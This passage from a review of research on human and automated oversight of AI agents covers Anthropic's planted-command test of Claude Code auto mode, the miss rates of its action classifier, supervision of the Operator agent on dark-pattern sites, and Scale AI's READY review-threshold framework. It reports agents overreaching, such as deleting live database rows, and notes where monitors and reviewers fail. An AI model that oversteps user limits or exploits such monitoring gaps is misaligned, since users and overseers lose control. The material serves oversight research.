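Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and users refuse 3% of the harmless ones, perhaps because they wanted something done differently. They approve 96.9% of all requests if they catch every dangerous one and 97.0% if they catch none. A user who refused only the dangerous requests would approve 99.9% and look even more careless.

Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which shows that they don't accept everything. But a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command does, and users may reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds.

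With a planted command, every approval is a miss, so the refusals give the detection rate that the approval rate can't.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The testers must have answered many ordinary requests, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of those they refused, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with the 13.6%. If they refused 3%, like ordinary users, their d′ (the ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones) was about 0.8. If they also refused 13.6% of ordinary requests, it was zero. The decline over a session is ambiguous for the same reason. If refusals of ordinary requests had fallen from 3% to 0.5% over the same stretch, the testers would have been just as able to tell the two kinds of request apart, only less willing to refuse.

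The classifier's false-alarm rate comes from an earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In 10,000 actions from the company's own staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Combined with its 89% detection rate, that gives a d′ of about 3.9. This figure is rough because the two rates come from different tasks and probably different versions of the classifier. But the classifier would keep its lead even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, which would give a d′ of about 2.9.

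A clearly dangerous command may be an easy case for a classifier. In the same post, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted (95% interval roughly 9% to 30%). Some of these actions were in the collection partly because people had refused them when they came up. Anthropic also wrote that for someone who reviews every action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) stress-tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. In a later outside test by the AI safety company Apollo Research, which used synthetic attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after that change.

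Because each tester met only one dangerous command, the experiment can't show whether everyone catches about one such command in seven, or one person in seven catches nearly all of them and the rest catch none. In the first case, a user who met five dangerous commands would have about a 52% chance of stopping at least one, while in the second, six users in seven would never stop any. An advantage of using a single command is that testers had no earlier trap to warn them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people saw their results halfway through, and some began to expect hidden faults.

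Nothing in the test environment belonged to the testers, so a mistake would do them no harm. A sensible person might therefore put little effort into checking and approve a destructive command on a machine they'll never see again. But knowing they were being evaluated could have made the testers more careful, so it's hard to say which way the setting biased the result.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It reports that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. The vendor recorded the answers, which is some protection against bias, but Anthropic doesn't say who chose the commands or how many different ones there were. If the same few kept recurring, the 89% figure is based on only a few distinct cases, however many testers saw them.

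People can do much better than 13.6% when approving actions is their whole task. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of those the task required, a d′ of about 1.8. They read plain descriptions instead of commands, had no other work to do, and faced a set of actions in which more than a third deserved refusal. Some of their misses are also debatable. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome.

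The low figure therefore comes from people who were doing other work when a rare danger interrupted them. Ordinary users of coding agents are in much the same position, so this experiment is more relevant to them than Yan's, which has better measurements.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026, where users did have something to lose. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allow the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

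This evidence answers part of the objection about stakes, because people approved harmful actions in their own projects. It is weaker as a comparison of the two modes, because the percentages are shares of flagged sessions and Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged sessions in each mode. For example, suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the risk per session was the same.

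Users also choose their own mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and anyone who follows that advice puts their riskiest work in the manual group. But auto mode allows longer runs, which contain more actions that could go wrong. Randomly assigning users to the two modes and counting harm per session or per action would settle which mode leads to more harm.

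### Instructions that make reviewers look for evidence

Weak approval isn't limited to programmers, and changing the instructions sometimes helps. *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Lee, 2026), presented at the AI Engineer World's Fair 2026, describes an experiment on the people who check for cheating in the Duolingo English Test. An automatic detector flags typing patterns that suggest a test taker is copying text instead of composing it. Trained proctors then review the recording and decide whether to uphold the alert.

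The researchers took old sessions in which nobody had cheated, added fake alerts pointing to particular moments, and gave the sessions to proctors as ordinary work. The proctors, who regularly scored above 90% on the company's own accuracy checks, upheld half of the fake alerts.

The team then rewrote the guidelines, leaving the detector and the interface alone. The new version told proctors that an alert was only preliminary and that they had to find independent evidence in the video before upholding it. In signal-detection terms, a wrong output here is a fabricated alert, so rejecting one is a detection and rejecting a genuine alert is a false alarm:

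| | Original guidelines | New guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated alerts rejected | 50% | 71% |
| Genuine alerts rejected | 9% | 13% |
| d′ | 1.34 | 1.68 |
| c | 0.67 | 0.29 |

The proctors rejected more of both the fabricated and the genuine alerts, so they had become readier to reject alerts. If nothing else had changed and d′ had stayed at 1.34, proctors who rejected 13% of genuine alerts would have rejected about 58% of fabricated ones. To reject 71% of fabricated alerts, they would have had to reject about 22% of genuine ones. Taken at face value, the criterion shifted and discrimination also improved, and the improved discrimination accounts for more than half of the 21-point gain.

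That would make sense, because the new guidelines sent people back to the video, where they could find information that wasn't in the alert. A warning to be sceptical would more likely have shifted only the criterion. But the two sets of guidelines came from successive studies, with no random assignment between them, and Lee gives no intervals around the rates. A modest error in the 13% would considerably shrink the gain in d′.

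Whether the change was worth making depends on how many alerts are false. If 100 of 1,000 alerts were false, proctors would uphold 29 of them instead of 50, so 21 fewer honest people would be flagged. But they would also reject 117 genuine alerts instead of 81, so 36 more cheats would get through. Since the results affect university admissions and visas, a testing company could reasonably accept that trade-off.

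### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

An approver sees one request at a time. Someone watching an agent use a website sees more, but may look only where the agent looks. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this on mock shopping, social media and video sites. Each site contained one "dark pattern", a design that steers people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share personal data.

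Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others. Operator uses websites through the screen, as a person does. Participants watched a recording of the agent and could pause it, let it run to signal approval, or skip it if they disagreed.

Averaged over the 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time alone and 85% of the time as supervisors. Supervision did better in ten tasks, the same in four and worse in two, with only about 11 people in each condition of each task. Tang and colleagues had earlier run Operator by itself on the same sites, and splitting the tasks by what it did there is revealing:

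| What Operator did by itself | Tasks | People alone | People supervising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided the manipulation | 11 | 90% | 98% |
| Stopped to ask the user | 5 | 33% | 54% |

Supervisors scored nearly perfectly on tasks the agent would have handled well without them. In the five tasks where the agent handed the decision back, which are the ones that test human judgement, supervisors avoided the manipulation only about half the time. On the site that pressed visitors to register an unnecessary account, 25% of supervisors avoided doing so, compared with 40% of people working alone.

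Even the improvement needs some caution, because stopping the task counted as avoiding the manipulation, and participants often stopped when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. Every site had a dark pattern, so a person who stopped every task would have scored 100%. As with the planted command, there is no false-alarm rate, so we don't know how often the same people would have stopped an agent on a site without one.

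Supervisors also reported seeing no manipulation more often, in 66% of tasks compared with 59% when working alone. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and working that out took attention away from the page. The recordings may have made people more passive than a live agent would, since they couldn't take over. The personal data at risk was also fictional.

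### Replacing approval or redesigning it

Anthropic concludes from results like these that a classifier should make routine decisions, while people keep the high-stakes ones and any the classifier hands back. Its evidence makes this hard to dispute for a typical user, who would otherwise approve nearly everything or turn the checks off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started with permission checks bypassed.

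In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) agrees that constant requests for approval don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims, especially those about malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. He would rather limit which data and tools an agent can reach, so that a wrong decision can do little harm.

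Developers and administrators will probably have to set those limits, because Yan's experiment suggests that ordinary users won't set firm ones. A third group in the experiment wrote standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask". They then approved most of what the agent asked about, and blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who decided on every action. Yan recruited some of this group later and without random assignment, but their preference for "ask" is clear.

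Another objection is that auto mode hands decisions back to users when something may be going wrong and they have been paying the least attention. It returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Yan tested a related arrangement in which a model allowed eight of the 18 actions and passed ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. People blocked only 53.9% of those seven, no better than the group without a model.

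Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, start from this problem and argue for redesigning agents around human attention. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who supervise automation for long lose the skill and awareness they need to step in. They draw on Bainbridge's 1983 account of the "ironies of automation", which described the same problem in industrial systems. Their remedies include making people state their own view before seeing the agent's, grouping related actions so a person can review them together, and scheduling breaks and regular practice without AI.

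They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but argue that tired people won't read them closely and that some explanations increase misplaced trust. They also concede that users may dislike the systems that make them think hardest.

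Mitchell and colleagues offer a largely untested programme, and the planted-command test casts some doubt on parts of it. Breaks and rotation could at best return people to their early-session performance of 17%. More informative approval requests look more promising. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 31 of 290 incident reports partly to requests that showed users a command without its effects.

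*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested such a redesign with 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set at the start. Often, volunteers could spot the violation only by considering earlier steps, as when a file for an approved recipient contained data the user had said not to share.

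| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.8 | 33 seconds |

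People became better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, and also somewhat more willing to refuse. Most of the improvement came from showing them more facts. Compared with listing the same facts in a log, stating the consequence had an adjusted estimate of 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals, but the interval ran from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more, so the difference could be chance.

Reviewing 100 requests at 33 seconds each would take 55 minutes, and Claude Code can make that many in a day. Nobody will read them all with care, and 12 decisions are too few to show how soon people would stop trying. Good requests are therefore practical only if something else handles the routine ones. Mitchell and colleagues allow for this by listing both automatic checks and limits on what needs approval. They disagree with Anthropic mainly about what people need to handle the remaining decisions well.

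Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, in agents' everyday work and treating missed ones as a sign that a reviewer needs a break or more training. This would turn Anthropic's one-off experiment into a continuing measurement on work that people care about. They acknowledge that it is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better. Frequent canaries could also inflate the measured detection rate, because a reviewer who meets a planted error every day has more reason to stay alert than one who meets a real error once a year.

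## How much human review an agent needs: the READY framework

If people can't carefully check all of an agent's work, someone has to decide which cases they will check. One common rule is to accept the agent's work when it reports high confidence and send the rest to a person. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for setting the confidence cut-off. The AI data company Scale AI released the method in September 2026 as READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). An organisation states how often the finished work must be right, and the method looks for the cheapest way to divide cases between the agent and reviewers that meets the target.

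The evaluators first run the agent on cases with known answers and record its confidence and whether it was right. They then split the cases in half. On the development half, they pick the confidence threshold that meets the target with the least human review. They apply that threshold unchanged to the held-out half. The agent qualifies only if a lower confidence bound on its success rate on the held-out half also reaches the target. If it fails, they may not adjust the threshold and try again on the same cases.

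### From accuracy to a review rate

Let c be the share of cases that the system accepts automatically, and a the agent's success rate on those cases. The remaining share, 1 − c, is the review rate. Let h be the share of reviewed cases that come out right (the paper writes it as a_h, and it is unrelated to the harm rate h in the earlier formula for user edits). Accepted cases contribute ca to the overall success rate and reviewed cases contribute (1 − c)h, so the reliability of agent and reviewers together is

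$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,h$$

The agent's overall accuracy, a₀, doesn't appear here, but it is easy to bring in. If the agent was right on a share b of the cases it sent to review, then a₀ = ca + (1 − c)b. Substituting for ca gives

$$R = a_0 + (1-c)(h-b), \qquad \text{so for a target } Y, \quad 1-c = \frac{Y-a_0}{h-b}$$

Each reviewed case therefore adds h − b on average, which is how much better the reviewer does than the agent on those cases. If reviewers do worse than the agent would have, review lowers reliability.

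Suppose two hypothetical agents are each right on 72.5% of cases, the target is 76%, and there is no sampling error. Agent A's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, so it is right on 72.5% of the cases it sends to review, the same as on the rest. Agent B is right on only 40% of the cases it sends to review.

| Reviewers' success rate (h) | Review rate for agent A | Review rate for agent B |
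|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.5 / 17.5 = 20% | 3.5 / 50 = 7% |
| 0.8 | 3.5 / 7.5 = about 47% | 3.5 / 40 = about 9% |

Weaker reviewers hurt agent A far more. Reviewers with 80% accuracy are only slightly better than the agent on a typical case, so agent A needs many reviews to gain 3.5 points.

The cost per case is the cost of running the agent, k_m, plus the cost of a review, k_h, multiplied by the review rate:

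$$C = k_m + k_h(1-c)$$

If a run costs $1 and a review $30, and reviewers succeed 90% of the time, agent A costs $7 per case and agent B $3.10. If these costs are the same for every case, the cheapest policy for a given agent is the one with the least review. But difficult cases probably take reviewers longer, so Chatrath and colleagues recommend using the actual cost of each case where an organisation has it.

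### Whether confidence picks out the errors

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of letting a classifier decline difficult cases to work by Chow in 1970. The usual way to judge such a system is the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among accepted cases against the share of cases accepted. If confidence is informative, the error rate falls as the confidence threshold rises and the system accepts fewer cases. For agent A the curve would be flat.

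The area under this curve depends partly on the agent's accuracy, so READY also reports AUROC, which measures ranking alone. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Assigning confidence at random scores 0.5 on average. An agent that reported 95% confidence in every right answer and 90% in every wrong one would be badly overconfident but would score a perfect 1, because a threshold between the two numbers would separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

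Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agents on 750 clinical audits. In one type of audit, the agent decides whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It uses tools to search the patient's record, works out baseline kidney function, and applies the published criteria. It then answers "yes", "no", "indeterminate" because data are missing, or "indeterminate" because the case is medically ambiguous, and gives its confidence as a percentage.

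The agents' AUROC scores ranged from 0.563 to 0.711, so their confidence was informative but far from reliable. Across agents, AUROC was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (−0.12). Qwen 3.7 Plus, for example, had the highest AUROC but one of the lowest accuracies.

The paper mainly compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were right on 72.5% and 72.8% of the development cases, respectively. On the half of those cases where it was most confident, Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time, which implies about 61% on the other half. GPT-5.4's figures were 79.2% and about 66%. Both agents' confidence therefore helped predict their mistakes, and Sonnet 5's was the better predictor.

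### Choosing a threshold and testing it

A threshold that just reaches 76% on the development cases may have done so by luck, and would then often fail on new ones. Chatrath and colleagues therefore chose thresholds that reached 81% on the development half, a margin of five points. Over a range of targets, 95% of the policies chosen this way qualified on the held-out half, compared with 46% of those chosen without a margin. They did not have clinicians review the cases that fell below the threshold, and instead assumed that h was 0.9.

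The held-out results for the two agents were as follows. The counts of right verdicts follow from the published rates.

| On 375 held-out cases | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to review | 111 (29.6%) | 147 (39.2%) |
| Agent right on accepted cases | 221 of 264 (84%) | 178 of 228 (78%) |
| Agent right on reviewed cases | 61 of 111 (55%) | 82 of 147 (56%) |
| Estimated reliability, if h = 0.9 | 85.6% | 82.8% |
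| Lower bound on reliability | 82.6% | 79.7% |
| Lowest h at which the policy qualifies | 0.677 | 0.805 |

For Sonnet 5, the estimate is 0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.9, or 0.856. The lower bound replaces 0.837 with the lowest success rate reasonably compatible with 221 right answers in 264. An exact binomial calculation at 95% confidence gives about 0.795, which lowers the total to 0.826. This is above 0.76, so the policy qualifies.

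The last row gives the break-even human performance, found by solving the same sum for h. Sonnet 5's accepted cases contribute at least 0.704 × 0.795, or 0.560. Reviewers must supply the remaining 0.200 from 29.6% of the cases, so they need to succeed on at least 67.7% of those. GPT-5.4's reviewers would need to succeed on 80.5% of theirs.

The threshold can also be judged by how well it separates wrong verdicts from right ones, measured as d′. Sonnet 5's threshold sent 50 of the agent's 93 wrong verdicts (54%) and 61 of its 282 right ones (22%) to a person, a d′ of about 0.9. GPT-5.4's sent 57% of the wrong verdicts and 32% of the right ones, a d′ of about 0.6. Sonnet 5's other 43 wrong verdicts, more than one case in nine, would go out without human review. READY counts all these errors equally. An organisation can set an additional limit on severe errors, but the clinical study didn't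 use one.

### What the review rates mean

Both agents needed more review than the 20% required by the agent with useless confidence in the invented example, because a five-point margin raised their target from 76% to 81%. With uninformative confidence, an agent as accurate as Sonnet 5 would need about 49% review to reach that target, and one as accurate as GPT-5.4 would need about 48%. Sonnet 5 actually needed 29.6% and GPT-5.4 needed 39.2%, because their confidence was informative.

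The margin also means that these review rates are higher than the agents needed. With a target of 71%, the same procedure gave Sonnet 5 a looser threshold that sent only 12% of cases to review. That threshold had a lower bound of 78.3% on the held-out half, so it would have met a 76% target too. The evaluators couldn't have known this beforehand, and choosing the threshold afterwards would defeat the purpose of holding cases out. But 29.6% is the review rate this cautious procedure produced, and a larger development set would probably justify a smaller margin.

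The two agents were equally accurate only on the development half, where Chatrath and colleagues chose the pair. On the held-out half, Sonnet 5 was right 75.2% of the time without review and GPT-5.4 69.3%. The difference in review rates is still a fair result, because it comes from thresholds chosen when the two were equally accurate. The difference in break-even performance, 0.677 against 0.805, partly reflects Sonnet 5's better accuracy on the held-out cases.

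Of the 16 agents, 14 qualified while still handling some cases alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified only by sending every case to a person, which is the same as not using it. It gave only five different confidence values, and no threshold between them was good enough. GLM-5.2 failed. It sent 10.9% of cases to review and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but its lower bound was 72.5%. With so few cases under review, even perfect reviewers couldn't have raised the bound to 76%.

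Comparing agents at a single target is also unreliable when an agent gives few distinct confidence values. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 were both right on 66.4% of development cases, and Qwen ranked its answers better, yet Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on 33.9%. Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target by 11 points. Chatrath and colleagues recommend comparing agents over the full range of targets instead. An organisation could also review a random share of the cases tied at one confidence value, which would allow review rates between those set by the thresholds.

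Chatrath and colleagues also tested a simpler rule, which sent every "indeterminate" verdict to a person and applied the confidence threshold only to the rest. They expected this to waste reviewers' time, since "indeterminate" is sometimes the correct answer, but the rule did about as well as confidence alone and on average sent slightly fewer cases to review (48.9% compared with 53.0%). Indeterminate verdicts were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for definite ones, so they were a useful warning. The researchers still prefer to rely on confidence, because the rule works only while indeterminate verdicts remain unreliable, but they acknowledge that using both confidence and verdict type would be better.

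Review rates also depend on what counts as success. Chatrath and colleagues tested a stricter standard that required the agent to reach the right verdict without prohibited shortcuts, such as ruling out an abdominal infection without testing the fluid. Under this standard, Sonnet 5's review rate at the 76% target rose to 41.6% and GPT-5.4's to 46.9%. Two of Google's Gemini models went from about 38% to full review.

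### How much depends on the assumed reviewer

Chatrath and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with other values of h. The last column averages all 16 agents over 31 targets of up to 85%.

| Assumed h | Sonnet 5, target 76% | GPT-5.4, target 76% | Average, all agents and targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 41.6% | 68.8% | 76.3% |
| 0.85 | 29.6% | 49.9% | 65.1% |
| 0.90 | 29.6% | 39.2% | 53.0% |
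| 0.95 | 25.6% | 29.3% | 44.6% |
| 1.00 | 25.6% | 27.2% | 38.9% |

The two agents need almost the same amount of review if reviewers are perfect, but GPT-5.4 needs 27 points more than Sonnet 5 if reviewers succeed 80% of the time. The size of the paper's headline difference therefore depends on the reviewers' success rate, which nobody measured. The direction of the difference is more reliable, since Sonnet 5 needed less review at every rate tested.

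The margin also accounts for part of the steep rise at 0.80. The development target there is 81%, which is higher than the reviewers' own success rate, so the agent has to outperform them on the cases it handles without review. Nine of the 16 agents couldn't do this at any available threshold, so all their cases went to review.

Xue, Chatrath and Zhu write in *Introducing READY*, the company's announcement, that reliability "tops out at the human reviewer's own accuracy". This was true in the study, where accepted cases were right less than 90% of the time at every threshold. It is not true in general, because overall reliability is a weighted average of the reviewers' accuracy and the agent's accuracy on the cases it keeps, so it exceeds the reviewers' accuracy whenever the agent's does. If reviewers are right on 80% of cases and the agent on 84% of those it keeps, overall reliability is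 above 80%.

The announcement also reports that every agent needed full review at a target of about 85%. The margin raises that target to 90% on the development half, which equals the reviewers' assumed success rate. Any agent that is right on less than 90% of the cases it keeps will therefore bring the average below the target, however well it ranks them. Because the result follows mostly from the chosen target and the assumed reviewer success rate, it is little evidence about the agents.

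An agent that costs more to run but needs fewer reviews is cheaper overall only if reviews cost enough. In the benchmark's results, a run cost $0.92 on average with Sonnet 5 and $0.73 with GPT-5.4. Sonnet 5's lower review rate makes it cheaper overall once a review costs more than about $2, as a clinician's review certainly would. At $30 a review, the total per case is about $9.80 with Sonnet 5 and $12.50 with GPT-5.4. With perfect reviewers, the break-even price rises to about $12 because the two review rates are then so close.

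### How good reviewers would have to be

The benchmark's own checks suggest that an h of 0.9 may be optimistic for a clinician. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who introduced the 750 cases in *CliniCARE-Bench*, had three AI models work out the answers from detailed criteria and took the majority verdict as correct. Clinicians then judged a sample, working from the models' reports instead of searching the records themselves. They agreed with the majority verdict in 64 of 70 cases (91%), including every case where all three models had agreed but only 18 of the 24 (75%) where the models had split two to one.

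Two clinicians also independently judged another 25 cases and agreed on 80% of them. When they disagreed, at most one could be right, so their average accuracy across the 25 cases was at most 90%, the value assumed for h. The sample is small, and clinicians searching the records themselves might do better or worse.

Cases sent to review are also unlikely to be typical. An agent tends to be unsure when the record is incomplete or contradictory, which makes the case harder for a person too. In the invented example, agent B needed only 7% review because it did so badly on the cases it flagged. If reviewers also find those cases hard and get 57.5% of them right instead of 90%, agent B needs 20% review, the same as agent A needs with reviewers who are 90% accurate. Good ranking can therefore save less work than the formula suggests when h is held fixed.

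The split cases give a rough idea of how much this could matter. If reviewers succeeded on 75% of the cases they received, only five of the 14 qualifying policies would still pass, including Sonnet 5's but not GPT-5.4's. The 75% is uncertain (its 95% interval runs from about 53% to 90%), and the cases that divide three models may not be the ones on which a particular agent is unsure. The 75% also measures agreement with the official answer, which may sometimes be wrong.

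Chatrath and colleagues anticipate much of this in *READY or Not*. They acknowledge that h may change with the threshold because a stricter policy may send reviewers harder cases. They describe every qualification as conditional on the assumed h, and they publish the break-even value so that an organisation can compare it with its own reviewers. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, qualifies at an assumed h of 0.90 but needs at least 0.89, so an h only slightly below the assumed value could disqualify it. Chatrath and colleagues advise organisations that estimate h from a sample of reviews to use the lower end of the confidence interval, and they call for future evaluations to measure reviewers directly.

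These are good replies. The break-even figure is probably the most useful part of the framework, because it turns an unmeasured assumption into a requirement that people can test, often with little effort. If reviewers got 27 of 30 escalated cases right, the lower bound on h would be about 0.76, above the 0.677 that Sonnet 5's policy requires. GPT-5.4's policy would require more evidence, but 54 right out of 60 would be enough.

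As with the plan edits, the result depends on both the share f of wrong answers that reviewers fix and the share g of right ones that they spoil:

$$h = b(1-g) + (1-b)f$$

About 55% of the verdicts that Sonnet 5 sent to review were already right. If reviewers leave all of those unchanged, they need to fix about 28% of the wrong ones to reach Sonnet 5's break-even point. For GPT-5.4 they need to fix about 56%, and an h of 0.9 would require fixing nearly 80% for either agent. Catch rates in the studies described earlier were often lower, at 39% for silent defects in code and 13.6% for planted commands. A reviewer who knows that the agent was unsure should be more alert than those participants, but 80% is still a high rate to assume.

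### Reviewers who see the agent's answer

The value of h may also depend on what the system shows the reviewer. Under READY, each organisation defines its own review process, so a reviewer might see the agent's verdict, only a notice that the agent was unsure, or nothing from the agent. Calculations like READY's need a single value of h for the arrangement the organisation uses, and a value measured under a different arrangement may not hold.

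Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians. Each clinician read nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. They read the first three cases without AI. For the other six, some clinicians saw all of a model's predictions. The other clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to mislead. The results below cover only the diagnoses for which the system would withhold the model's prediction. About 89% of those predictions were wrong.

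| What clinicians saw | Right treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The model's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Wrong predictions significantly lowered accuracy. Hiding them recovered some of the loss. Accuracy was still seven points lower than without AI, but that difference could be due to chance. However, clinicians who saw the message missed significantly more treatments than they did without AI. Some may have taken a hidden prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though everyone in that group had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the diagnoses still on the screen came to mind more easily than the hidden ones.

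An organisation that tested its clinicians without AI and used the result as h could therefore overestimate them. The study doesn't show by how much, because it focused on wrong predictions. In READY's clinical audits, more than half of the two agents' escalated verdicts were right, and showing those to a reviewer might well help. The net effect depends on how many right and wrong answers the reviewer sees, as the formula with f and g shows.

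Telling people that the AI has deferred can also improve their work. Bondi and colleagues asked people to look for animals in photographs from motion-triggered cameras, using 80 images that an AI system had deferred on because its predictions were too uncertain. The researchers varied whether participants saw the system's prediction and whether they were told that it had deferred. People did best when they knew about the deferral but didn't see the prediction. The images had been chosen so that half of the predictions were wrong, no better than chance.

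A difference between the two experiments may explain the results. Participants looking for animals answered one question per image, and the system either gave a prediction or didn't. The clinicians made three related decisions and saw predictions for some of them, so a missing prediction could look like a clue. A clinical audit with a single verdict is closer in structure to the animal task, but an agent's written report contains many partial findings that could sway a reviewer even if the system hid the verdict. The safest way to find h is to have reviewers work through escalated cases on the screens they will use.

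### Intervention during a run

All these results concern a decision made after the agent has finished. Changing the threshold doesn't change anything the agent did, so Chatrath and colleagues could test hundreds of policies on the same 12,000 saved runs without rerunning the agent.

Approving an action, correcting a step or taking over partway through does change the run. If a clinician corrects the agent for using the wrong baseline for kidney function, the agent may then look up different test results and reach a different verdict, none of which is in its saved run. The goal in READY is still to meet a target at the lowest cost, but evaluators have to rerun the agent under each policy they compare, with real or simulated people intervening. Trying 20 policies on 375 development cases would take 7,500 new runs and cost about $6,900 at Sonnet 5's average cost per run, not counting pay for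 supervisors.

Chatrath and colleagues give formulas for this extension but leave large-scale tests to future work. Simulated reviewers would make such tests affordable, but Collaborative Gym's simulated users poorly predicted how often real people finished the work. In these settings, evaluators can also no longer treat h as a single number to assume and vary afterwards, because when someone steps in affects both what the agent does next and how much work is left for the person.

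The review rates also apply only to the mix of cases in the test. The benchmark's designers deliberately included more unclear cases than a random sample would contain, and all the records came from one American medical centre. At a hospital with more straightforward cases, the same agent might need less review, or the frozen threshold might not separate right answers from wrong ones as well. Xue and colleagues write that a READY result isn't meant to transfer to another workflow, and Chatrath and colleagues recommend monitoring an agent after deployment to decide when to test it again. That monitoring would have to include checking a random sample of the confident answers, as some of the teams interviewed about deployed agents already do.

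## How the measures differ and what goes wrong in user studies

The seven main cases all concern people checking an AI system's work, but they count quite different things:

| Case | Who did the checking | Main measures | Right answer known? | What the measures miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGDebugger | 14 people from Microsoft | Descriptions of errors; whether edits led the agents to the right answer | Yes, and participants knew it too | Whether anyone would have noticed the failure |
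| *Plan-Then-Execute* | 248 people from a recruitment site | Quality of plans and results; trust in each | Yes | Whether people judged the outcome well, since trust in a plan counted against the plan's text |
| Magentic-UI | 12 employees of a technology firm in each study | Judgements of finished answers, time, confidence | Yes, in the second and third studies | Whether people could correct the answers they rejected |
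| *Looks Fine to Me* | 36 people who knew Python | Whether they found and fixed planted defects | Yes | How often they damaged or doubted correct code |
| Claude usage logs | Ordinary users and business customers | Auto-approvals, interruptions, length of turns | No | How many errors went unnoticed |
| Planted command | 1,053 hired testers | Whether they refused one dangerous command | Yes | How often they refused harmless ones |
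| READY | Nobody (the method assumed reviewers who were right 90% of the time) | Share of cases that need review | Yes, for the agent's verdicts | Whether real reviewers are that good |

The catch rates in these studies can't be ranked against each other, because the errors aren't equally hard to spot and fixing an error takes more than rejecting it. People rejected 54% of wrong web answers, fixed 39% of silent defects and refused 13.6% of dangerous commands.

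### Two proposed lists of measures

Researchers have no standard set of measures. In *AI CHAOS!*, a proposal for a workshop on human oversight, Khadar, Cecil and colleagues (2026) write that the field lacks clear concepts and methods for putting oversight into practice. Two other papers from 2026 propose measures, but neither tests them on people.

Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, that having an approval button shows very little. They want evaluations to measure detection, the quality of people's interventions, time, mental load and recovery.

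Detection was measured most often, with three of the seven cases counting how many known errors or dangerous commands people caught. The quality of interventions was studied less, though *Plan-Then-Execute* scored plans before and after editing, and *Looks Fine to Me* measured recognising a defect separately from fixing it.

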